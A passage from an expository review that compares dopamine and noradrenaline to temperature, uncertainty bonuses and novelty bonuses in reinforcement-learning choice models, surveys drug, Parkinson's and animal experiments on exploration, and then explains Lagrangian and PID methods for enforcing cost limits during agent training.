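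The theory has more trouble explaining why cues for free food make rats press a lever faster, since the cues don't make pressing any more worthwhile. Niv suggests that the rats mistakenly count free rewards as earned ones. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove unless researchers can measure which rewards an animal counts as earned.

An animal can work faster without exploring more. A rat that presses twice as fast makes twice as many choices, but it may divide them between two levers in the same proportion as before.

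### Dopamine or noradrenaline as the temperature

Humphries, Khamassi and Gurney (2012), in *Dopaminergic control of the exploration-exploitation trade-off via the basal ganglia*, propose that tonic dopamine in the striatum controls how random choices are. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, hold actions back by inhibiting them. In the striatum, cells with D1 receptors help to release an action, and cells with D2 receptors help to hold it back. Dopamine makes the D1 cells more sensitive and the D2 cells less so. If y_i is the remaining inhibition on action i, between 0 and 1, the model's chance of choosing that action is

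P(i) = (1 − y_i) / [(1 − y_1) + … + (1 − y_K)].

In simulations with 2 to 100 possible actions, more dopamine concentrated choices on the actions with the highest values, so entropy fell. In the choice model, more tonic dopamine corresponds to a lower τ. Most of the effect came from the D1 cells.

The direction of the effect depends on how other brain regions use this output. When the model subtracted the inhibition from those regions' other input, some settings reversed the effect, so that more dopamine made choices more random. This never happened when the inhibition divided the input instead.

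Humphries and colleagues also simulated people learning which of two symbols is rewarded more often. Dopamine changed which symbols the simulated people tried, and so what they learned, even though it had no direct effect on the learning rule. An experimenter could mistake this indirect effect on learning for a direct one.

This theory overlaps with incentive salience. *Putting desire on a budget* describes tonic dopamine as scaling how much learned values influence choice. In softmax, multiplying every option's value by κ has the same effect as dividing τ by κ. The theories differ when κ changes for only one kind of reward. A need for salt makes a salt cue more attractive, whereas a lower τ favours whichever option already had the highest value.

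Kenji Doya linked the temperature (τ) to noradrenaline instead. In his scheme, dopamine signals prediction error, serotonin sets how far ahead the learner looks (γ), and acetylcholine sets the learning rate. Humphries and colleagues accept that noradrenaline may shift attention between exploring and pursuing a goal, but they think dopamine controls the choice of action. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* compares drugs that act on the noradrenaline and dopamine systems.

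More random choices after a fall in dopamine would fit either theory, because weaker prediction errors can also make choices more random. Suppose a drug cuts positive prediction errors to a tenth of their size and leaves negative ones unchanged. The learned values of machines that pay 60 and 40 percent of the time then settle at about 0.13 and 0.06, instead of 0.6 and 0.4. With τ at 0.1 in both cases, the learner picks the better machine about 66 percent of the time instead of 88 percent.

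Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, found that rats given a dopamine blocker made more random choices. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* found a different pattern in patients. A cleaner test of dopamine's effect on exploration would change dopamine only after learning is complete, and measure choices before new prediction errors can alter the learned values.

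### Novelty as a bonus

Dopamine cells also respond to new and striking things that predict no reward, and the response fades as these become familiar. Kakade and Dayan suggest in *Dopamine Bonuses* that the cells add a bonus to the reward signal, much as designers do for artificial agents.

They also consider a shaping bonus, which depends only on the change in score from one situation to the next and so leaves the best policy unchanged. If a new object has a score of 1 and its surroundings have a score of 0, the bonus is +1 when the object appears and −1 when it goes. This could explain why dopamine activity sometimes bursts and then dips in response to something new. But brief uncertainty about what the object is would produce the same pattern, as with the empty box, so we can't tell from the shape of the response which explanation is right.

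Studies in people provide some support. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the model that best described participants' choices gave new items a higher starting value than familiar ones. Activity in the lower part of the striatum tracked this bonus and overlapped with the signal for ordinary prediction errors. But brain scans measure blood flow, so they can't show that dopamine was responsible. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes a study in which the midbrain responded to new items only when they were unexpected, which is also how it responds to rewards.

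### OpAL*: weighing benefits against costs

Newer models of the striatum combine several of these ideas. Jaskir and Frank, in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, present OpAL*, in which D1 cells learn the benefits of each action (G) and D2 cells learn its costs (N). After each prediction error δ, with learning rate α, the two weights change as follows:

G ← G + α × G × δ

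N ← N − α × N × δ

The score of an action is (1 + ρ) × G − (1 − ρ) × N, where G and N are learned weights and ρ is high when dopamine is high. Softmax turns the scores into choices. Each update is proportional to the weight, so large weights change fastest. The G weights therefore come to differ clearly between actions that are often rewarded, and the N weights between actions that are rarely rewarded.

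This helps most when rewards are scarce. If the best option pays 30 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, it fails so often that its estimated value keeps falling below theirs, and an ordinary learner keeps switching. OpAL* estimates how often the whole environment pays. Once it is confident that the rate is above or below 0.5, it sets

ρ = k × (estimated reward rate − 0.5).

With k at 20, a value used in the simulations, a rate of 0.25 gives ρ = −5. The multiplier on N rises from 1 to 6, and the multiplier on G falls to its minimum of zero. Low dopamine in this model gives more weight to the differences between poor options, whereas in the model by Humphries and colleagues it makes choices more random.

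In Jaskir and Frank's simulations, OpAL* generally learned to choose the best option faster than versions with fixed dopamine or without the proportional updates. When rewards were scarce, its advantage over the fixed-dopamine version roughly doubled as the number of options rose from two to six. The model also predicts that high dopamine makes people more willing to gamble, because it gives benefits more weight than drawbacks.

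### Turning novelty into an uncertainty bonus

Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, use the same two pathways differently. In their model, (G − N)/2 estimates an option's average reward and (G + N)/2 estimates how much its rewards vary, called the spread. The score is

average + λ × D × spread + noise

where D is dopamine and λ is the strength of its effect. If D were constant, the animal would always favour options with variable rewards, even ones it knew thoroughly. Wang and colleagues therefore make D fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the animal has tried the option. The spread divided by √n measures how unsure the animal should still be about the average. For an option with a spread of 5, this uncertainty is 2.5 after four tries and 0.5 after a hundred. Dopamine thus supplies the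 uncertainty bonus φ of the choice model. If D is also noisy, it adds random exploration that shrinks as the animal learns.

They checked the shape of this signal in recordings of 58 dopamine cells in monkeys that saw new pictures, each followed by juice with a fixed probability. Between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, the response depended on how often the monkey had seen it, not on the chance of juice. The response faded with the number of views, n, roughly as 1/n^0.79, faster than the ideal 1/√n, and levelled off above zero. After 16 views, the fading part would be at 11 percent of its initial size, compared with 25 percent in the ideal case. The constant part leaves a lasting preference for variable rewards, which the ideal rule would not have.

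Wang and colleagues also fitted the model to people's choices between two options, and a mixture of directed and random exploration fitted best. The brain-based model did not differ significantly from a standard Kalman filter on one measure of fit, which penalises extra parameters heavily, but it did better on another. People's choices therefore support the mixture more clearly than they support the proposed brain mechanism.

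Wang and colleagues also reported that OpAL* did badly in simulated bandit games. In *Many roads to minimizing regret*, Hewson, Jaskir and Frank (2025), two of whom created OpAL*, traced this to how the comparison was run. The other models' settings had been fully optimised, while OpAL* was limited to a coarse set of values with τ no higher than 1, so it explored too little for ten options. They also found errors such as wrong starting weights. After corrections, both models did well, and OpAL* did better when rewards varied continuously. However, OpAL* did just as well in those games with its dopamine adjustment switched off, so the results are not evidence that the adjustment helps.

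Good scores in simulations can't show which model describes the brain, but the two models make different predictions about unfamiliar options in a place where rewards are scarce. The model by Wang and colleagues predicts a strong, brief dopamine response to each new option, while OpAL* predicts low dopamine at the time of choice. Both predictions could be true if the brief response occurs on top of a low background level, and Hewson and colleagues suggest combining the two models.

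### What would count against each match

| Brain quantity | Proposed counterpart | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Phasic dopamine | Prediction error (δ) | Bursts stay with the food after the animal has learned that a cue predicts it, as in goal-trackers |
| Dopamine's effect on a cue | Incentive salience (κ) | A change in appetite alters the cue's pull only after the animal has tried the reward again |
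| Tonic dopamine | Net reward rate | The level stays the same when a task pays more for the same effort |
| Tonic dopamine in the striatum | Temperature (more dopamine, lower τ) | Choices stay equally random when dopamine changes after learning is complete |
| Noradrenaline | Temperature (τ) | Choices stay equally random when noradrenaline changes |
| Dopamine's response to novelty | Novelty bonus | Blocking the response leaves the preference for new options intact |
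| Dopamine level in OpAL* | Weight on benefits relative to costs (ρ) | Raising dopamine helps as much in choosing between two poor options as between two good ones |
| Dopamine's response to novelty in the model by Wang and colleagues | Multiplier that turns spread into an uncertainty bonus | Blocking the response has the same effect whether an option's rewards vary a lot or hardly at all |

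## Experiments that change dopamine and watch exploration

The theories make conflicting predictions about how changing dopamine affects exploration. If tonic dopamine lowers the temperature τ, blocking dopamine should make choices more random. If dopamine supplies a bonus for unfamiliar options, blocking it should make animals less likely to try them. Researchers have tested these predictions by giving drugs, by studying Parkinson's patients on and off their medication, and by comparing animals, or people, with different dopamine-related genes. The results support a link between dopamine and how strongly reward guides choice, but they conflict on the direction of that link and on dopamine's role in directed exploration.

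### Blocking dopamine in rats

Cinotti and colleagues trained 23 rats to choose among three levers. One lever gave a reward more often than the other two, and the best lever changed from time to time. In different sessions, the rats received different doses of flupenthixol, a drug that blocks D1 and D2 dopamine receptors.

A rat that leaves the best lever just after a reward is probably exploring. The rats did this less often as they learned which lever was best, but more often at higher doses of the drug. The difference between doses persisted in the last eight trials before the best lever changed. By then, a rat that only learns more slowly should have nearly caught up, whereas a rat that chooses more randomly should still be doing worse.

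The model fit supported the same conclusion. τ rose significantly at doses of 0.2 and 0.3 milligrams per kilogram, while the learning rate and the rate of forgetting did not change significantly. When Cinotti and colleagues simulated rats in which only the learning rate or only τ changed, the fit correctly identified which had changed each time. Fits of four other models, including an ε-greedy one and one with an uncertainty bonus, also indicated that the effect was on random exploration. But the rats knew all three levers well, so the task was a poor test of novelty seeking.

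### Why smaller rewards look like a higher temperature

Flupenthixol weakens the effect of phasic as well as tonic dopamine, so the rats may have registered each reward as smaller than it was. Cinotti and colleagues prove that, in a simple learner, this has exactly the same effect on choices as a higher τ. Suppose the drug multiplies every reward r by k, a number between 0 and 1. The learner starts with values of zero and updates the value Q of the option it has just chosen:

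Q ← Q + α × (k × r − Q)

If Q was k times its drug-free size before the update, it is still k times that size afterwards, because every term has shrunk by the same factor. Forgetting keeps the proportion too, if it reduces the values of the other options by a fixed percentage. Softmax then divides each value by τ, and

(k × Q) / τ = Q / (τ / k).

A learner choosing between options with values of 0.6 and 0.4, with a τ of 0.2, picks the better one 73 percent of the time. If a drug halves the reward signal, the values become 0.3 and 0.2 and the figure falls to 62 percent, the same as the original values would give with a τ of 0.4. A drug that acts only on the signal the animal learns from can therefore show up in the fit as more random choice, with no change in the learning rate α.

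The match is exact only if the values start at zero and the drug shrinks the reward. If the drug instead shrinks positive prediction errors, as in the earlier example, the values don't all fall by the same fraction.

The same algebra says what to expect in a learner with an uncertainty bonus φ. If rewards count half as much and the bonus keeps its size, then

(value / 2 + φ × uncertainty) / τ = (value + 2φ × uncertainty) / (2τ).

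A researcher who fits the choice model in ordinary units of reward would find that φ, τ and the repetition bonus ρ had all doubled. If φ changes but τ doesn't, a change in the size of rewards probably isn't the explanation.

### Amisulpride in three tasks

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to use a task with nothing to learn. *Bidirectional modulation of reward-guided decision making by dopamine* (Dias Maile, Gruendler and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 31 men made 500 choices in each of three sessions. For each choice, the screen showed two options with the size and probability of their rewards. The men took something different before each session: 400 milligrams of amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 receptors; L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine; or a placebo.

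Amisulpride reduced the influence of both reward size and probability on the men's choices, and L-dopa increased it. Neither drug changed the relative weight of size and probability, so the men's appetite for risk stayed the same. In the choice model, amisulpride acted much like a higher τ and L-dopa like a lower one. Since the men had no values to learn, dopamine must be able to affect choice other than through learning. The effect was modest, though, and neither drug changed how often the men made the statistically better choice.

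The same dose of amisulpride had a different effect in a foraging game. Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, gave 69 people amisulpride, a placebo or propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors. The players picked apples from virtual trees that gave fewer apples with each harvest. Walking to a new tree took 6 or 12 seconds, depending on the orchard. Players do best if they leave a tree when its next harvest would bring in less than the orchard's average for the same time, which is about 6.7 apples with the short walk and 5.7 with the long one.

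The dopamine blocker amisulpride made people in this experiment more sensitive to rewards and costs. They responded more strongly to the size of the last harvest, how fast the tree was running out and the length of the walk.

In the third task, amisulpride reduced exploration. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration*, ran four experiments with 159 people in all. Participants learned which of two symbols was more likely to earn them money. Some of these symbols also appeared in other pairs, where participants could lose money or receive a painful stimulus. People made more errors on the money pairs when one of the symbols also appeared in a loss or pain pair, whether it was the better or the worse symbol in the money pair. They also explored more. In the last experiment, amisulpride removed both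 effects.

Lin and colleagues count any choice of the lower-value symbol as exploration, which includes both mistakes and deliberate checks. Amisulpride may have weakened the influence of past punishments, leaving reward to guide the choice. In the apple game, leaving a tree counts as exploration, but a player who only wanted apples would also leave at some point. Neither result shows that amisulpride reduces random exploration as defined for the rats, but together they rule out the simple idea that blocking D2 receptors makes all choices noisier.

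### L-dopa and tyrosine in healthy people

Chakroun and colleagues gave the 31 men in their four-machine game 150 milligrams of L-dopa, a placebo, or 2 milligrams of haloperidol, another D2 blocker. They expected L-dopa to increase both random and directed exploration and haloperidol to reduce both.

L-dopa instead reduced directed exploration. The men chose the machine they were most uncertain about 2.8 percentage points less often than with placebo. In the fitted model, φ fell, while τ and ρ did not measurably change. The share of exploiting choices rose by 2.6 points, just short of statistical significance. Earnings and the number of switches stayed about the same. Haloperidol had no measurable effect on any of the parameters.

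Brain scans suggest a possible reason for the fall in φ. Under L-dopa, activity in the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked the total uncertainty about the four machines less closely. The drug may have weakened the men's sense of how uncertain they were without changing the weight they gave to uncertainty. Their choices alone can't distinguish a weaker sense of uncertainty from a lower weight on it, because the model multiplies the two.

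*Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* (Brands, Knauth and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 63 people, roughly half of them women. Participants took 2 grams of tyrosine, an amino acid the body uses to make dopamine, on one day and a placebo on another. On tyrosine they chose the best machine 1.6 percentage points more often and switched 2.4 points less often. The fitted τ fell slightly, and tyrosine had much the same effect in women as in men.

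Before collecting the data, Brands and colleagues publicly registered the prediction that tyrosine would reduce directed exploration. Their registered model gave no good evidence of this. They then tried a model in which habits build up over many choices, instead of depending only on the last one. This model fitted better, and in it tyrosine lowered φ and the strength of habits as well as raising exploitation.

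The rise in exploitation is the more secure finding because it appears in the raw choices and in both models. The fall in φ deserves less weight because it depends on a model that the researchers chose after seeing the data. But it agrees with the L-dopa result, and models that leave out habit are known to misestimate φ. If the habit model measures its bonuses in units of reward, then by the algebra above, a drug that made rewards count for more would lower τ, φ and the habit bonus together. That single change could explain all three effects. The body also makes noradrenaline from tyrosine, so dopamine may not be the only cause.

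### Parkinson's disease on and off medication

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and levodopa (L-dopa) partly makes up for the loss. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson’s increases directed but not random exploration* describes an experiment with 68 patients who took the drug regularly. Each patient did the task at a randomly assigned time, either an hour or two after a dose or about four hours after one, shortly before the next was due. The controls were 35 people of similar age who had damage to nerves outside the brain.

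Patients and controls played eight rounds of 25 clicks, searching for rewards on a grid of 64 tiles in which neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards. Patients off medication clicked a tile they had already uncovered only 3 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for patients on medication and 26 percent for controls. A third of the patients off medication never did so. Rewards for the off-medication group barely improved during a round, while those of the other two groups clearly did.

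In the fitted model, patients off medication had a higher uncertainty bonus than medicated patients and controls, while τ did not differ between groups. Patients off medication also generalised less than controls from one tile to its neighbours. The estimates for medicated patients were similar to those for controls.

A simple calculation supports the finding about τ. Someone clicking completely at random would land on an already uncovered tile about one time in six. Patients off medication chose uncovered tiles much less often, and extra randomness would have pushed their rate up towards one in six. Something must have drawn them to new tiles or away from old ones. Smaller rewards alone don't explain this behaviour either, because they should have raised τ along with φ.

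Patients off medication may not have been exploring out of curiosity. They moved to an adjacent tile more often than the other groups did, and their moves depended very little on the last reward. The other groups searched further away after a low reward. Someone who habitually moves to an adjacent tile, regardless of reward, also uncovers many new tiles and seldom repeats one. The model has parameters for generalisation, uncertainty and randomness but none for such a habit, so the estimated uncertainty bonus may partly reflect it. Distant tiles are also usually more uncertain than adjacent ones, so a learner seeking information would have had good reason to choose them.

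### Mice and monkeys with extra dopamine

So far, more dopamine has mostly gone with more exploitation, but results from mice with raised tonic dopamine suggest the opposite. From birth, these mice have less of the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears dopamine after its release. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* reports that the experimenters expected the extra dopamine to make the mice greedier, meaning that past rewards would influence their choices more strongly.

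The mice lived in cages with two levers and had to earn all their food. One lever delivered a pellet for every 20 presses and the other required more, and the two swapped roles every 20 to 40 minutes. Ten ordinary mice learned to favour whichever lever required fewer presses. Ten high-dopamine mice reacted to each swap just as fast, but then divided their presses about equally and so worked harder for their food. The fitted learning rates were almost the same, at 0.042 and 0.044, while τ was about one and a half times as high in the high-dopamine mice.

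A smaller experiment, in which the same lever always required less effort, found no significant difference between the two kinds of mice. The high-dopamine mice were evidently not indifferent to effort. But a higher τ should have made them less choosy here too, so the parameter may reflect something more specific to changing conditions. These mice had also had extra dopamine all their lives, and their brains may have adapted to it in ways that a single drug dose would not cause.

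Rossi and Yin (2015), in *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning*, studied mice that lack the dopamine transporter. When a reward stopped coming, their licks became more variable in length almost at once, and they stopped licking sooner than ordinary mice. This fits the idea that extra dopamine makes behaviour more variable, though the mice were not choosing between options.

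A drug that blocks the dopamine transporter made monkeys more attracted to new things. In *Dopamine Modulates Novelty Seeking Behavior During Decision Making*, Costa, Tran and colleagues (2014) had monkeys choose among pictures with different chances of a reward, and occasionally replaced one picture with a new one. According to Pacific Standard's *Dopamine Might Be Behind Impulsive Behavior*, the three monkeys chose the new picture about 60 percent of the time on the drug and 55 percent on saline. In the model fitted to their choices, the drug raised the value the monkeys gave a new picture before trying it, but didn't affect learning or how firmly they exploited what they knew.

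Other animal work supports a link between dopamine and novelty seeking. *Seeking motivation and reward*, a review, reports that amphetamine injected into the lower part of the striatum makes animals work harder for striking sights that bring no reward, and that haloperidol reduces rodents' preference for new objects. But novelty seeking does not depend only on dopamine. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, monkeys moved their eyes to familiar objects for a chance to see new ones, with no other reward. Switching off the zona incerta, a small area deep in the brain, reduced this behaviour, and many of the dopamine cells recorded played no part in controlling it.

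### Genes and prefrontal dopamine

The COMT gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and matters most in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. People with two copies of the gene's "Met" version have a slower enzyme and probably more prefrontal dopamine than people with two copies of the "Val" version. In *Prefrontal and striatal dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in exploration and exploitation*, Frank, Doll and colleagues found that Met carriers explored more when they were uncertain about how much reward an option would give. Genes that affect dopamine in the striatum predicted how well people exploited what they had learned. Chakroun and colleagues mention later work that also links COMT to random exploration.

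Blocking the enzyme with a drug is a better test than comparing people with different genes, who may also differ in other ways. *Dopamine, Locus of Control, and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* reports that the drug tolcapone, which blocks the enzyme, increased exploration in people with two Met copies but not in people with two Val copies. The two groups did not differ without the drug, so the original gene finding failed to replicate. The drug result still suggests that prefrontal dopamine can promote exploration in some people, and that the effect of changing dopamine depends on a person's starting level.

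### Why the results disagree

| Learners | Change in dopamine | Random exploration | Directed exploration or novelty seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, three levers | Blocked | More | No clear change |
| Men, rewards shown on screen | Blocked | More | Not tested |
| Men, rewards shown on screen | Raised | Less | Not tested |
| Men, four machines | Raised | No clear change | Less |
| Men and women, four machines | Probably raised (tyrosine) | Less | Less, in one of two models |
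| Parkinson's patients, grid | Low, compared with medicated patients | No clear difference | More |
| Mice, two levers | Raised from birth | More | Not tested |
| Monkeys, new pictures | Raised | No clear change | More |

Differences between brain regions explain some of the conflict. Frank and colleagues' results suggest that prefrontal dopamine might encourage people to explore, while dopamine in the striatum helps them exploit. A pill reaches both regions, so its net effect would depend on which one it changes more. But the two roles don't divide neatly between the regions, because the mice that chose more randomly have raised dopamine in the striatum, and amphetamine in the striatum makes animals seek out new sights.

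Blocking a receptor can also fail to reduce dopamine's effect. Dopamine cells have their own D2 receptors, which limit further release. A D2 blocker removes that limit, so the cells may release more dopamine even as the drug blocks some of it from acting on the receiving cells. Chakroun and colleagues raise this as a caution about haloperidol, and it could explain the lack of any effect in their experiment. It might also help explain amisulpride's contradictory results, although the two that conflict most directly used the same dose. None of these drug studies in people measured dopamine release, so the explanation is hard to check.

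The type of receptor matters too. In *Distinct roles for primate caudate dopamine D1 and D2 receptors*, marmosets with fewer D2 receptors in part of the striatum responded erratically from trial to trial, while those with fewer D1 receptors performed much like normal animals. This supports the view that animals that lose D2 receptors can still learn but are less able to use what they learned when choosing. In *Role of dopamine D2 receptors in optimizing choice strategy*, mice without D1 receptors explored uncertain options more than ordinary mice. The human gene findings also link dopamine to exploration, but in those findings more exploration went with more dopamine, so the direction looks reversed.

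The sharpest contradiction in the table is that L-dopa made men less interested in uncertain machines, while the transporter blocker made monkeys more interested in new pictures. Differences between the tasks resolve it. The men had played all four machines many times and were uncertain only about those they had neglected, whereas the monkeys had never seen the new pictures. Dopamine could well make new options more appealing and rechecking familiar ones less appealing. Testing this would take one experiment that gives the same learners the same drug and offers them both new options and familiar ones they have not tried recently.

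The choice of model matters most where the effect is small. Brands and colleagues reached different conclusions about directed exploration from the same choice data, depending on how their model handled habits. In their data, a person's φ on one day predicted their φ on the other fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation for τ was about zero. Tyrosine may have caused some of that instability. Still, if τ varies this much from day to day, one session per person is a weak basis for linking it to a gene.

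### Noradrenaline as the rival

Cremer and colleagues cite some more direct evidence for noradrenaline's role: raising it made rodents choose more randomly, and blocking it made monkeys more consistent. Both results fit Doya's proposal that noradrenaline sets τ. Noradrenaline may work as a reset signal that interrupts what the brain is doing and makes it rely less on what it has learned.

If noradrenaline adds randomness, as the animal experiments suggest, blocking it with propranolol should have made people in Cremer and colleagues' study follow the value of the trees more closely. Instead, they used this information less. Cremer and colleagues still take the result as support for noradrenaline's role in random exploration. Propranolol blocks only one family of noradrenaline receptors and also slows the heart, which may partly explain the mismatch with the animal experiments.

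*Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* tested dopamine and noradrenaline in the same task. People chose a completely new option more often when they had more choices ahead of them, as a good explorer should. Neither the dopamine drug nor the noradrenaline drug changed how often people chose the new option. This is some evidence that dopamine does not produce a novelty bonus in people, but the blocker could have been too weak, or the sample too small, to show an effect. The evidence that noradrenaline sets the temperature is about as strong as the evidence that dopamine does, and the direction of the effect varies across experiments for both.

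### How far the analogy holds

The distinction between learning a value and acting on it is the best-supported part of the analogy. When researchers changed dopamine in rats, mice and monkeys, the animals' choices changed but the fitted learning rate did not. The proof about smaller rewards weakens this evidence, since a change in the learning signal can produce the same pattern. The experiment with rewards shown on the screen doesn't have this weakness, and dopamine also changed how strongly reward guided choice there.

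No single setting of an artificial agent corresponds to dopamine. The idea that tonic dopamine controls temperature is contested. Most of the drug results fit a version in which more dopamine means a lower τ, but the high-dopamine mice contradict it and amisulpride's effects vary with the task. The evidence for an uncertainty bonus is weaker. The model that turns dopamine's novelty response into such a bonus predicts that more dopamine should increase directed exploration, but in healthy men and Parkinson's patients, more dopamine reduced it. The evidence that dopamine drives novelty seeking is stronger in monkeys than in people.

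Engineers can use this algebra before the biology is settled. Halving a softmax agent's rewards will make it explore more unless the engineer also halves τ and any bonus that doesn't shrink with the rewards. If an agent becomes erratic after a change to its training, the engineer can freeze its learned values and check whether its choices are still too random for those values. If so, the choice rule is at fault; otherwise, the values have probably moved closer together, and the engineer can check the reward signal.

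It also makes sense to give an artificial agent separate settings for the learning rate, temperature, uncertainty bonus and novelty bonus, and to change one at a time. Drugs can't do this in a brain, which is in large part why these experiments are hard to interpret. The biology gives no reason to prefer particular values for these settings. Animals explore under pressures such as hunger and danger that an artificial agent doesn't share, so a balance that suits a mouse earning its food is a poor guide to what would suit a robot.

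## Turning a limit into a weight that adjusts itself

A designer may not know what temperature or bonus weight an agent needs, but may know what result would be acceptable. For example, a robot in training might have to keep a minimum level of variety in its choices, or keep the average damage it causes below a maximum. A common method adds a weighted term to the reward for each limit, and adjusts the weight during training until the agent meets the limit.

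### What a constraint can limit

| What the designer limits | Example | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the policy | Average entropy of at least 0.5 | Keeps the agent trying different actions |
| Reward given up to explore | Exploring must not lower the task score | Cuts exploration that doesn't pay off |
| Cost incurred | At most 0.25 units of damage per action on average | Discourages harmful trials |
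| Distance moved | A maximum KL divergence from a reference policy | Keeps the agent near behaviour the designer trusts |
| Actions available | No motor speed above a set maximum | Rules some trials out completely |

A limit on the available actions is often the easiest to enforce. The designer removes the forbidden actions, or replaces each with the nearest permitted one, and the limit holds from the first step of training. The other limits usually apply to averages. No single action breaks a limit on average damage, so the designer can't enforce it by removing actions. The agent has to learn a policy that meets the limit.

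### Fixed penalties and constraints

The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed penalty, so that the agent trains on reward − w × cost. The designer chooses w to control the cost, but only finds out the resulting cost after training. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a neural network that had to work with half its parameters removed. Finding a fixed penalty weight that achieved this took seven full training runs, whereas a method that adjusts the weight during training can do it in one.

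They also trained a classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude. Fourteen left the average at 54 percent or less, and six pushed it to 75 percent or more. When they let the weight adjust itself and tried the same 20 numbers as its step size, 15 of them hit the target. The classifier was then 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the fixed penalty that came closest. A finer search might well have found a penalty that worked, so the experiment mainly shows that a step size is much easier to choose.

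A fixed penalty is also easy to weaken without anyone noticing, because lowering w looks like routine tuning. Raising a damage limit from 0.25 to 0.3 is a visible change that others can question. But Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often better when there is no meaningful threshold, as with a mild preference for smooth movement.

### Deriving the multiplier

Let R be a policy's average reward, C its average cost and d the limit. The designer wants the highest R for which C ≤ d. The Lagrangian combines them into one quantity:

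L = R − λ × (C − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If C is above d, the opponent can raise λ forever and L falls without limit. If C is below d, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to R. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy that meets the limit.

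Training approximates this contest by alternating between the two sides. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, and then the training program moves λ in the direction that lowers L:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

where η is the step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is too high and falls when there is room to spare. Between updates λ × d is a constant, so the agent is simply training on reward − λ × cost. A fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

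### Why the multiplier swings

Suppose a risky action earns 1 and costs 1, a safe one earns 0.4 and costs nothing, and the average cost may not exceed 0.25. If the agent takes the risk with probability p, its average reward is 0.4 + 0.6p and its average cost is p. The best permitted policy takes the risk a quarter of the time and earns 0.55. The Lagrangian is

L = 0.4 + 0.25λ + (0.6 − λ) × p.

With λ at 0.59, a higher p raises L, so the agent always takes the risk, while at 0.61 a higher p lowers L, so it never does. At exactly 0.6, L is 0.55 whatever p is, so the agent is indifferent and has no reason to choose a p of a quarter. No fixed penalty reliably produces the best policy here. Ramirez and colleagues give a worse case, in which the right answer doesn't even tie for best under any penalty weight.

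Suppose λ now adjusts, starting from 0 with η at 0.1, and the agent switches at once to whichever action is best, taking the risk when the two tie. It takes the risk nine times in a row and breaks the limit each time. After that, λ cycles through 0.675, 0.65, 0.625 and 0.6, and the agent plays safe three times for every risk. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.25, but at any moment the agent's policy is either to always take the risk or to never take it, so stopping training at an arbitrary point leaves one of those two policies. Saving the policies from a whole cycle and picking one at random for each action would give the right mixture.

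Real policies change gradually, which tends to make the swings bigger. By the time the agent has cut back on the risk, λ has climbed well past 0.6 and takes a long time to come down. If p changes at a rate of k × (0.6 − λ) and λ at a rate of η × (p − 0.25), then the acceleration of p is

p″ = −k × η × (p − 0.25).

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so p keeps swinging around 0.25 and breaks the limit for half of every swing.

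### Damping the swings

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary update is what engineers call integral control. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. They add the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller:

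λ = max(0, K_P × (C − d) + K_I × total + K_D × rise)

where "total" is the running sum of C − d, kept at zero or above, and "rise" is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. K_I plays the part of η.

The proportional term responds to the current violation and vanishes when the violation ends. In the spring equation it adds a friction term, −k × K_P × p′, where p′ is the rate of change of p. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing towards the limit, so it can prevent a violation that the other terms would correct only after it began.

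The table shows the example for an agent that starts at p = 0.5 and changes p by 0.5 × (0.6 − λ) after each update of the multiplier. K_I is 0.5 in both columns, and K_P is 1 in the second.

| Updates | Chance of the risky action, integral term only | With a proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 85% | 58% |
| 4 | 64% | 37% |
| 6 | 6% | 24% |
| 8 | 0% | 21% |
| 12 | 6% | 25% |
| 16 | 48% | 25% |

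Without the proportional term, the agent goes on swinging between about 0 and 50 percent.

With the ordinary update, Stooke and colleagues saw swings or overshoot in most of their simulated robot tasks. A larger K_I also removed the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding a proportional term steadied the cost while keeping rewards high over a wide range of K_I. A controller tuned for the example would respond too slowly if every reward were ten times larger, because the critical λ would be 6 instead of 0.6. The researchers addressed this by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's, which made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

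*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier on its own tasks, even after a lot of tuning. This may be compatible with the advantage Stooke and colleagues found for PID control, since in their experiments the proportional term mattered little once K_I was high.

Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, also subtracts a term that grows with the square of the violation, (c/2) × (C − d)². In the example, the agent's best response near the limit becomes

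p = 0.25 + (0.6 − λ) / c.

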